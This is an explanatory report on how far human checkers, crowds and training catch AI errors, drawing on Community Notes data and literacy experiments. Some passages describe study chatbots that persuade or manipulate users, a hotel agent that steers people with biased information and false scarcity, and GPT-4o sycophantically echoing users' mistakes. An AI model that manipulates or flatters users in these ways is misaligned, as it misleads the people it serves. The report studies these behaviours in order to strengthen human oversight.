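Suppose five people see the same AI error and judge it independently, and one report is enough to get it corrected. The error goes uncorrected only if all five miss it, so the chance of that is the product of their five miss rates. If each person catches 20% of errors, that chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the group catches about 67% of errors.

| Five people | Average skill | Errors the group catches |
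|---|---|---|
| Each catches 20% | 20% | 67% |
| One catches 80%, four catch 5% | 20% | 84% |
| Each catches 5% | 5% | 23% |

The uneven group does better than the equal one because, for a given average miss rate, the product of the five miss rates is largest when they are all equal. However, the uneven group depends heavily on its best member. If she leaves, the other four together catch only 19% of errors.

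Acting on any single objection also produces many false alarms. If each of the five independently flags 10% of correct outputs by mistake, 41% of correct outputs will receive at least one objection. Somebody then has to work out which objections are right.

People also have to report the errors they notice. If each user notices 20% of errors but reports only 5% of those, the chance that any one user reports a given error is 1%. It would then take about 110 users to report 67% of errors, whereas five would be enough if they reported every error they noticed. An error that thousands of people see will probably still get reported, but one that a chatbot makes in a handful of conversations may not.

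### When a majority decides

A vote protects better against false alarms, but it needs most of the voters to be right.

| Five voters | Average skill | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time | 60% | 68% |
| Two right 90%, three right 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Each right 40% of the time | 40% | 32% |
| Two always right, three always wrong | 40% | 0% |

Uneven ability helps a majority vote slightly when voters are right 60% of the time on average, but it can make the vote wrong every time when most voters are wrong. For example, three people who are always fooled will outvote two who detect every error.

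Adding independent voters makes a majority vote more accurate if each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. In the 16-country experiment on COVID-19 headlines, pooling ordinary people's ratings separated true from false headlines well. But participants in the 2026 LinkedIn experiment recognised only 43% of AI-altered posts. If every post were equally hard to recognise, a majority of five such people would catch 37% of them, and a majority of 101 only about 8%.

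### Weak detectors in the same place

In a hypothetical team of ten, two people each catch 80% of the errors they see, and the other eight each catch 5%. The team is split into two groups of five that see different errors. If each group has one strong detector, both groups catch 84%. If both strong detectors are in the same group, that group catches 97% and the other catches 23%, an average of 60%. The average is lower because the second strong detector mostly catches errors the first also catches, while the other group has no strong detector.

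Language divides people in this way, as Community Notes on X shows. Volunteers in this programme write short corrections, called notes, and rate one another's work. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, examined 671,358 notes in 79 languages, written between September 2024 and June 2025. The programme had caught on in some language communities but not in others. X uses more lenient publication rules where there are few contributors, but this cannot help with posts that have no notes.

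The gap between languages may be growing. The news site Indicator reported that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% in 2025, while the number writing in Japanese rose by 8%. Japanese contributors were also over-represented among the most prolific writers and far more likely than average to have their notes rated helpful.

A small minority of contributors writes a large share of the notes on X's Community Notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, with data updated to June 2026) found that the top 1% of note writers had written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that about a tenth of contributors had written 58% of all notes, helpful or not. One strong detector is worth more than several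 weak ones, so this concentration is not necessarily a weakness, but it makes the system depend on a few people who could stop at any time, and on what those people happen to read.

New authors are also less likely to keep contributing than they used to be. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Having a first note published may encourage people to write another. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared authors whose notes narrowly passed or failed, and estimated that publication raised the chance of a second note by 9.6 percentage points, though the true effect could range from a 3-point fall to a 24-point rise.

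Contributors are anonymous, so these studies cannot show their ages or levels of education. It is therefore unknown whether false posts that circulate mainly among older people receive fewer corrections.

### Errors that nobody catches

The calculations so far assume that each person has a separate chance of catching each error. Suppose instead that half of all errors fool everybody, and that each person catches 40% of the rest. Each person still catches 20% of all errors on average, but five people together now catch 46% instead of 67%, and adding more people can't raise that above 50%.

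A study of teaching videos shows how much a group of checkers could catch and what it can miss. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, to rate 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The participants scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw scores and explanations from an AI judge based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. After they discarded unclear cases, 26 planted errors remained.

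The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, where catching an error meant clearly disagreeing with the false score. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. They caught undue praise more often (51%) than undue criticism (40%). The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, so busy workers without such a reminder might catch fewer errors.

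If the 12 experts' judgments were independent, at least one of them would catch 99.9% of the planted errors, but at least one would also object to 72% of the correct scores. Requiring three objections would still catch 95% of errors while flagging only 11% of correct scores. Two such experts would catch 69% of errors if one objection were enough. The EU's rule for identifying people works this way, since either checker can block a match. The rule's requirement that they check "separately" matters because a second checker who simply trusts the first adds nothing.

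One real mistake shows why the assumption of independence is too optimistic. A biology video placed DNA replication in prophase I, a stage of cell division, but replication happens earlier. The AI judge detected the mistake, but all 12 experts who rated the video missed it, so no rule for combining their opinions could have caught it. Dong and colleagues put the upper limit at 16 cases in which the AI detected something the experts as a group had overlooked. A single researcher who had seen the AI's comments decided the correct scores, which may have favoured the AI.

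Checkers can also miss the same errors because they avoid the same work. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) found that Community Notes contributors tend to neglect claims that take more effort to assess, even about vaccines, where they should be strongly motivated. The study measured difficulty by asking survey participants, who may not find the same claims hard as experienced contributors do. But if the pattern is real, recruiting more volunteers would mostly add checks to the easy claims.

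Asking an AI for help can create another shared weakness, because a thousand people who check a story with the same chatbot may all repeat its mistake. Agreement between different parts of an AI's answer can also mislead people. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed the AI's advice more often when they saw that its verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed, though agreement made the advice no more likely to be right. Seeing the two disagree did not change people's decisions.

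### A month of help from a chatbot

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills of the people meant to check it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a study, apparently run in 2025, in which 67 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom judged pairs of news pictures and captions, some real and some AI-generated. At each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

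Participants were on average 21 percentage points more accurate while they had the chatbot. But when they then judged new items without it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of this decline came from fakes. In the fitted trend, accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points per session, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Participants had become less able to tell fake items from real ones and more inclined to answer "real".

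This decline is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a drop from performance before the study, but it was measured from a test that participants took after using the chatbot in the first session. When they judged items at the start of a session, before any help, they scored 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session. That difference could be due to chance, since the true change could lie between a 15-point fall and a 2-point rise. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the larger decline, because participants seem to have partly recovered between sessions. The study also had no comparison group that worked without a chatbot for a month, so boredom or harder items in the last session could also have lowered scores.

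The 21-point gain was measured after the researchers had tested the AI on 55 items and removed the six it misjudged, so the AI was nearly always right. Participants who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, which helped them here. People who change their answers this readily may be just as easy to mislead when the AI is wrong.

About a quarter of participants felt they were improving, according to MIT News, so people may not notice that they need more practice. The way the chatbot helps may also matter, since people tended to do better on fakes when unaided if their chatbot had asked guiding questions, and worse if it had given the answer at the start. These links come from an exploratory analysis of many conversational habits, and some may be due to chance.

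The main concern for oversight is that the same event could affect many checkers at once. If most of them normally ask a chatbot, they will all have to manage without it on the day it fails or gives a wrong answer about breaking news.

### Ignored alarms

Noticing an error does little good if nobody acts on it. In the teaching-video study, experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. The experts had scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, so keeping their own score was often the right response to a planted error. But the researchers learned of the experts' objections only because they asked separately whether the experts agreed with the AI. A company that recorded only final scores would have learned little about when its AI was wrong.

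Most notes written for Community Notes are never shown to the public. X shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. This rule is meant to stop one political side from using notes against the other. Published notes are often accurate and useful. In research cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. Another study found that reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

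Yet only 9.4% of the notes written since January 2024 have reached helpful status, while 87.1% still lack enough agreement. The share reaching that status fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. Some unpublished notes should not be published, and others duplicate a published note or argue that a post needs no correction. But Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation had not been published.

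For example, in June 2026 a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but X showed none of them because raters could not agree, according to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. Under the single-alarm rule, each of those notes counts as a successful detection.

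*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) argues that such failures follow from the rule itself. A false claim that divides people politically also divides the raters, so corrections are least likely to appear where disagreement is greatest. Truong and colleagues used X's published algorithm to show that a small fraction of hostile raters could also keep helpful notes from appearing. Lowering the threshold for showing a note would let through more of the accurate notes, but also more of the bad ones.

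If a group notices 84% of errors but only one in ten of those leads to a correction, about 8% of all errors get corrected. Doubling the share of noticed errors that lead to a correction would help far more than raising detection to 100%.

### Could machines carry the load?

If people are unreliable checkers, software could do much of the checking instead. The evidence is strongest for text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four automated detectors on 1,992 passages by people and by 2025 models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The best, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages, and performed well on short texts and on AI text that another tool had disguised as human. Two other commercial detectors were unreliable in those harder cases, and the free one was unsuitable for important decisions. Even the weaker commercial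 tools might beat most people, whose accuracy is close to chance.

Every AI text detector has to balance missing AI text against falsely accusing human writers. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first decide what share of human writers they are willing to accuse wrongly, then set the detector accordingly. With a limit of 0.5%, a university that screened 20,000 honestly written essays could still wrongly flag 100. Picture detectors face the same tradeoff. The AI model that flagged every AI portrait also flagged more than a fifth of real photographs.

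More fundamentally, these detectors test whether AI wrote a text, not whether the text is true. They could catch a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, but they can't help tenants check an answer that they already know came from a chatbot. Checking facts requires evidence from outside the text, and X now uses AI for some of this work.

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme for X's owner, describe an AI that searches the web and drafts notes using two versions of Grok. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. It needs fewer ratings partly because it deletes its notes when early reactions are poor. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers, so AI probably added corrections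 that volunteers would not have written, or at least not as quickly.

This system still depends on people, however. The AI writer receives only posts for which users have requested a note or signalled doubt in another way, such as asking Grok whether a claim is true. Even the widest selection of such posts left out about a quarter of the posts on which volunteers wrote helpful notes, and the AI proposed nothing for 30% of posts with a helpful note. People also decide which notes appear. More than half of the notes without a verdict had received fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for success, so more notes could leave raters with even less time for each. If one AI writes half of the published corrections, its blind spots will affect all the subjects it covers.

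Comparisons between AI and human notes give conflicting results. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes were rated helpful between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But X directs AI writers to posts that users want corrected and limits how much they can write if their notes fail, whereas volunteers can write about anything. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), a field test of one AI writer, found that 18.0% of human notes were rated helpful, compared with 13.1% of the AI's. However, the AI's notes were less often rated unhelpful (1.1% compared with 4.1%), and they tended to arrive later, so they had less chance to collect ratings.

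The AI in that test nevertheless had a higher success rate than 85% of individual human writers. Both results can be true if the best human writers produce many of the human notes. AI may therefore already do better than the typical volunteer, but not as well as the most skilled volunteers.

### Could a few skilled people carry it?

A few skilled people can be very effective. The five experienced readers, for example, together misjudged only one of 300 articles. Finding such people is the easier part. X gives "top writer" status to contributors with a record of helpful notes, and about 3.5% of the people who wrote notes in June 2026 qualified. Employers could similarly plant known errors in routine work and see who catches them. The tests would have to match the job, because people who are good at spotting fake faces are not reliably good at spotting fake voices.

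Time is a greater obstacle. In June 2026, X's AI writers received about 24,000 posts a day as a result of users' requests and doubts. Even at two minutes per post, checking them all would take about 100 skilled people working eight hours a day, and a proper fact-check usually takes much longer. Experts could more usefully review the cases on which ordinary users or detectors disagree, and sample some of the rest in case everybody has missed the same error. They would also need the authority to correct an error without waiting for a crowd to agree.

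Errors in chatbot conversations are harder for others to catch because the conversations are private. A skilled reader may happen to see a false public post, but only the tenant sees the chatbot's wrong answer about a notice period, so catching the error depends on that tenant alone. If the chatbot gives many tenants the same wrong answer, one accurate report could lead to a correction for all of them, provided that the company can distinguish it from mistaken complaints.

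## Do warnings, lessons and practice reduce mistakes?

Within minutes, short warnings and lessons can change how people respond to AI, but they often make people doubt good output as well as bad. The best evidence that people can become more discerning comes from training them to spot AI-generated pictures. A warning about persuasive chatbots makes people change their minds less, but nobody has shown that it helps them tell good arguments from bad. One lesson about ChatGPT's mistakes mainly led pupils to reject more of its correct answers.

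### Telling better judgment from more doubt

Suppose people accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Two different lessons could each reduce acceptance of wrong answers to 31%.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| After a lesson that improves discernment | 80% | 31% | 1.34 |
| After a lesson that only adds doubt | 63% | 31% | 0.84 |

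The lesson that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones and the lesson that makes them more doubtful would look equally good on a test made up only of wrong answers. When half the answers are right, the first lesson raises accuracy from 65% to about 75%, while the second raises it only to 66%.

Researchers can also show people a real picture and a fake one side by side and ask which is fake. Suspecting every picture doesn't help in this test, because the viewer has to choose one. In tests of persuasion, a lesson that improves discernment would make people more resistant to a misleading chatbot but not to an accurate one.

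### A warning about persuasive chatbots

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, published in September 2026, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a warning only a few sentences long. The warning was that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave an opinion, talked to a chatbot for at least three exchanges and gave their opinion again. The chatbot argued against their starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle.

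In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Some of them also read which side the chatbot would take.

| | Effect of warning on opinion change (points out of 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
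| Housing, general warning | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| 15 questions, general warning | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.0 |
| 15 questions, warning that named the chatbot's side | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |
| Both experiments pooled | −2.1 | −3.4 to −0.7 |

The pooled reduction in opinion change was 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Naming the chatbot's side added no detectable benefit, though by a rough calculation the experiment could have missed one of up to about 3 points.

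The 48% figure makes the warning look stronger than the 2.1-point figure does, since 2.1 points is only a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved on average without a warning. The two pooled figures weight the topics differently, and the percentage probably depends more on the housing experiment, where people seem to have moved less even without a warning. The 8.4-point average is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3), and it includes some change that the chatbot didn't cause, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. The warning may therefore have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than these figures suggest.

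Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results cannot show whether the warning improved discernment. General trust in generative AI was only 0.8 points out of 100 lower among people who saw the warning than among those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects specifically against political persuasion, but people can keep their general opinion of AI and still discount everything one chatbot tells them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a message about ChatGPT's political bias made people resist arguments that most economists would accept. The warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments might do the same, but Orchinik and Rand leave its effect on helpful persuasion to future research.

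### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson on 274 Americans in December 2025. About half spent around 15 minutes on LLMimic, a game in which the player plays a language model in training. Players predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers and then learn to choose the answers that earn a higher reward. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals. The other participants watched a video about the history of AI.

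Each participant then interacted with one of three agents based on GPT-4o. One raised money for a children's charity, one asked for money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels and favoured those marked "Featured". The payments were imaginary, but participants were told to treat them as real.

The odds of doing what the agent wanted were 42% lower after the game (interval 4% to 65%). Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of agreeing would have about a 37% chance. The agents succeeded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to build a general resistance to requests, whether they are legitimate or manipulative.

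The paper also reports signs of discernment, but they are weak. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no cause. However, the game may have changed who agreed to pay, so the two groups may not be comparable. Players also rated the hotel agent as more truthful than non-players did. This is doubtful evidence of better judgment, because the agent often gave biased information and made rooms seem scarce to steer people towards certain hotels.

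### Lessons about wrong answers

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a written lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school in October 2024. Nineteen pupils spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a solution by GPT-4o, and decided whether to use it. Half of the solutions were wrong.

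| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Difference | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The study's main figure for over-trust, 52.1%, covers both groups together. Pupils who had the full lesson accepted just under half of the wrong solutions, 7 percentage points less than the other group, but that difference could easily be chance. They also accepted 18 points fewer of the right solutions, which is unlikely to be chance. If anything, they were worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, though 36 pupils are too few to be sure.

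Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson created a general aversion to ChatGPT, because an aversion should also have reduced the acceptance of wrong solutions. But that acceptance may have fallen, since by a rough calculation the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. Some pupils may also have turned a solution down because they wanted to try the puzzle themselves.

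Taking more time didn't clearly help either. Pupils who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on the right solutions also rejected more of them. Spotting a wrong solution usually didn't lead to a correct answer. Of the 69 times pupils rejected a wrong solution, they then chose the correct answer from four options 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

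Puppart and Aru cite a more encouraging earlier experiment, by Morrill and Noetel in 2023, in which a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice and less likely to reject right advice. Urging people to be sceptical seems less useful. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, reports on two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. Telling them to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

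### Chatbots that agree too readily

A chatbot can also go wrong by repeating a user's mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people with little chatbot experience rank items in imaginary survival situations, discuss their rankings with GPT-4o and then revise them. Everybody did this twice, watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy, and did it twice more. Along with the video, 28 people got general tips on writing prompts, while the other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of a prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence.

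After the lesson on sycophancy, GPT-4o was much less likely to repeat a participant's wrong choice at the same place in the ranking. But it did not repeat fewer wrong choices overall, and the participants' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. Before the lesson, GPT-4o had followed this group's ordering of wrong choices unusually closely, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal.

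The lesson was meant to help people get better advice from the chatbot, not to help them recognise bad advice. Koyuturk and colleagues did not report how often people accepted good and bad suggestions, so their results cannot show whether people got better at telling the two apart or just became more doubtful of both. Both groups had also heard a general warning about sycophancy, so the experiment cannot show whether that warning helped.

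A longer, two-hour workshop in a French school gave more promising results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop two days earlier with 40 who had not. The workshop pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, had learned how language models fail and practised judging and improving prompts on unrelated topics. Both groups then worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out essential information.

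| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete questions used as suggested | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Incomplete questions used as suggested | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up asked after using an incomplete question | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Pupils rejected only slightly more of the complete questions with the workshop than without it, which suggests that it did more than make them doubtful. Their d′, a measure of how well they told complete questions from incomplete ones, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but that difference could be chance. Their judgments of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the question had been complete, which is better evidence that they had become more discerning.

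Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes instead of individual pupils, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The poor answers in this study came from missing information, and the workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against other sources. A tenant who asks a complete question and gets a false notice period would need to do that check.

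### Training people to spot AI pictures

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 32 US intelligence analysts took a 30-minute training session. An expert showed them 50 AI-generated pictures and pointed out errors such as deformed hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows. The session also included seven real photographs with flaws such as compression marks, to show that a flaw doesn't prove a picture is fake. The analysts judged about 40 pictures before the session and 40 different ones afterwards.

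Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts accepted more real photographs. Their published results point to a smaller gain with a different cause. Some analysts saw one set of pictures before the training and a second set after it, while the others saw the sets in the opposite order. The 9-point figure comes from a statistical term that, in this design, also reflects differences in difficulty between the two sets. It is safer to compare trained and untrained analysts on the same set. Averaged over both sets, that comparison gives:

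| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| AI pictures recognised | 78% | 86% |
| Real photographs accepted | 64% | 67% |

Overall accuracy therefore rose by 5 or 6 points, and most of the gain was on AI pictures. The analysts became better at telling AI pictures from real photographs, and they did not become more suspicious of the real ones. The researchers' signal detection analysis supports this, with a rise of 0.36 in d′, a measure of discernment, and a small shift towards answering "AI" that could be chance. However, all the analysts had the training, so some of the gain may come from practice on the first 40 pictures.

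A much shorter training session helped both ordinary people and people exceptionally good at recognising faces ("super-recognizers"). *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used artificial faces from StyleGAN3, an older generator. In about five minutes, participants saw examples of typical errors, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and judged ten practice faces with feedback. The trained and untrained participants were different people. The table's figure for real faces wrongly flagged as AI-generated is a rough estimate from the average d′ and c.

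| | Fakes flagged | Real faces flagged (approx.) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 37% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Untrained ordinary people did worse than chance at telling artificial faces from real ones, because they found the artificial faces more convincing. Training brought them up to chance. They caught 20 percentage points more of the fakes, but much of that gain came from losing their tendency to answer "real", and they wrongly flagged slightly more real faces. The trained super-recognizers caught 23 percentage points more of the fakes without flagging more real faces. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell fake from real, rose somewhat more than ordinary people's, but the difference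 was not statistically significant.

Gray and colleagues also ran the side-by-side test, in which being more suspicious of all faces cannot raise the score. Ordinary people picked the fake 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, while super-recognizers improved from 54% to 64%. Training improved discernment in both groups, but ordinary people still did no better than chance.

Other face trials found a clearer drop in accuracy on real faces. In research by Chen and colleagues that Kamali and colleagues review, training improved accuracy on artificial faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports a similar pattern among 184 people, with trained participants scoring 2.8 points higher overall than untrained ones. A gain that small could come from a change in bias alone. Someone with a discernment (d′) of 1 and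 a moderate lean towards answering "real" (c of 0.5) gets 67% right on a balanced test, and would get 69% right without the lean, even if their discernment stayed the same.

### Tips, examples or feedback?

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) is the most direct comparison of teaching methods. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to none. One group read five tips about errors in AI pictures, and another saw the same tips with example pictures. A third played a timed game of finding the errors. A fourth judged five real and five fake pictures with feedback but no tips, and a fifth read how image generators work. Everyone then judged five real and ten AI-generated pictures, some from Midjourney and DALL-E 3.

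The lessons raised accuracy on fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real pictures. This suggests that people got better at telling the two apart, but each person saw only five real pictures, so by a rough calculation the experiment could have missed a fall in trust of 4 or 5 points in any one group. According to Kamali and colleagues, pointing out typical errors worked best. People may therefore learn more from being told what to look for than from feedback alone, at least when they see only ten practice pictures.

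Tips without pictures have a mixed record. Gray and colleagues describe an older experiment by Bray and colleagues in which people who got advice about artificial faces scored around 60% and those who got none scored 51%, but the difference was not statistically significant. *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (2025) tested warnings and tips on US residents. According to Tudor's summary in *Can AI and Media Literacy Guidance Improve AI-Generated Content Detection?* (2026), tips alone improved detection, but a warning alone did not, and neither did a warning combined with tips. It is puzzling that adding a warning would cancel the benefit of the tips, so the finding needs to be replicated. Tudor's own experiment gave the same kind of guidance to chatbots posing as young adults, so it isn't evidence about people.

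It is hard to judge from these trials whether practice with feedback works better than a list of tips, because the pictures, participants and lesson lengths differ. Gray's short session combined examples with feedback, so it is impossible to tell which helped. The trials do suggest that people benefit from seeing errors in actual pictures. Such training only works if generated pictures still contain visible errors, and none of these trials is known to have used pictures from the newest generators.

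### Does media literacy protect people from deepfakes?

*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants in ten countries. People with more media literacy found deepfakes less credible and were less willing to share them, according to UT San Antonio's *Feeling more and believing less*. Kang concludes that media literacy education is the most practical defence.

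The results are evidence for that conclusion if researchers taught literacy to randomly chosen participants and found a difference afterwards. If they only measured the literacy people already had, the more literate participants may also have been better educated or more used to online video, and teaching others might not have the same effect. The pooled result is also limited to reactions to deepfakes, so a person who finds all videos less credible would look more literate by this standard. Kang and Valadez would need the same participants' ratings of genuine videos to show that discernment was higher.

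### Why a better questionnaire score is not enough

Many lessons are judged by whether they raise people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire. Most of these questionnaires ask people to rate themselves, and a review cited by Kamali and colleagues found little evidence that they actually measure AI literacy. Someone who has just had a lesson on AI has a reason to report knowing more about it. Even if they do know more, that may not help them spot a particular mistake.

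In several of these experiments, questionnaire scores had little relation to behaviour. People who played LLMimic rated their AI literacy higher than people who watched the video did (55.2 compared with 51.4 on a scale up to 70). But people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, and the increase in ratings did not explain the game's effect. After the full lesson, Puppart and Aru's pupils felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they were no better at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. The workshop in the French school changed pupils' behaviour but barely changed how they described their views of AI. Across all 116 pupils, the correlation between these questionnaire answers and the final score was 0.01.

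News reports can hide the difference between what people know about AI and what they say they know. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes "AI-literate users" as more overconfident, but the Aalto study behind the article measured literacy by self-ratings. Even scores from a knowledge test would need checking against behaviour. Clerc and colleagues planted faulty material among good material and recorded what people accepted. This method shows more directly whether a lesson has reduced mistakes.

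## Do the gains last, and do they reach the people who need them?

The benefits of a good course can last for months. Teenagers in India who took six hours of classes on false health claims were still better at judging such claims about four months later, and so were their parents. There is much less evidence on AI errors, though one kind of training helped people spot artificial faces for at least 20 days. Most courses also reach only people who sign up, who are often already better at the task.

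### Raising the average and narrowing the gap

A course can improve everyone's judgment and still widen the gap between people. Suppose half of a town's adults are graduates, who score 70 on a test of spotting AI errors, and the other half score 60.

| | Graduates | Others | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70 | 60 | 65 | 10 |
| Everyone attends, graduates gain 10 and others gain 4 | 80 | 64 | 72 | 16 |
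| Half of graduates and a tenth of others attend, each gaining 8 | 74 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 13.2 |
| Everyone attends and gains 8 | 78 | 68 | 73 | 10 |

If graduates learn more from the course, the gap grows to 16 points, even though non-graduates also improve. If the course helps everyone equally but more graduates enrol, the gap still grows to 13.2 points. If everyone attends and gains the same amount, the gap stays the same. To narrow it, a course has to help non-graduates more than graduates or reach a larger share of non-graduates.

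Some tests hide a widening gap because graduates who already score close to the maximum have little room to improve. The others will seem to catch up even if both groups learned the same amount.

### Six hours of classes in Bihar

*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a long course in a trial with 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in Bihar, India's poorest state. Between November 2023 and March 2024, students in about half of 583 villages attended four 90-minute classes on false health claims, with homework in between. They learned how people and news media can be biased, how to check a claim, and how to talk to relatives who spread false claims. Students in the other villages took four classes in conversational English, so extra teaching alone cannot explain the results. The course covered health myths rather than AI, and only about one student in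 nine owned a phone.

In the weeks after the last class, the researchers visited about 12,000 of the students and asked them to rate eight health claims, four true and four false. Six of the eight had not come up in class. About four months after the course, the researchers phoned 2,059 randomly chosen students and one parent or guardian of each. The table shows how far ahead those in the course villages were, in standard deviations.

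| | Weeks later | About four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Students, health claims | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Students, political claims | Not tested | 0.31 |
| Students, judging sources | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Parents, health claims | Not tested | 0.27 |

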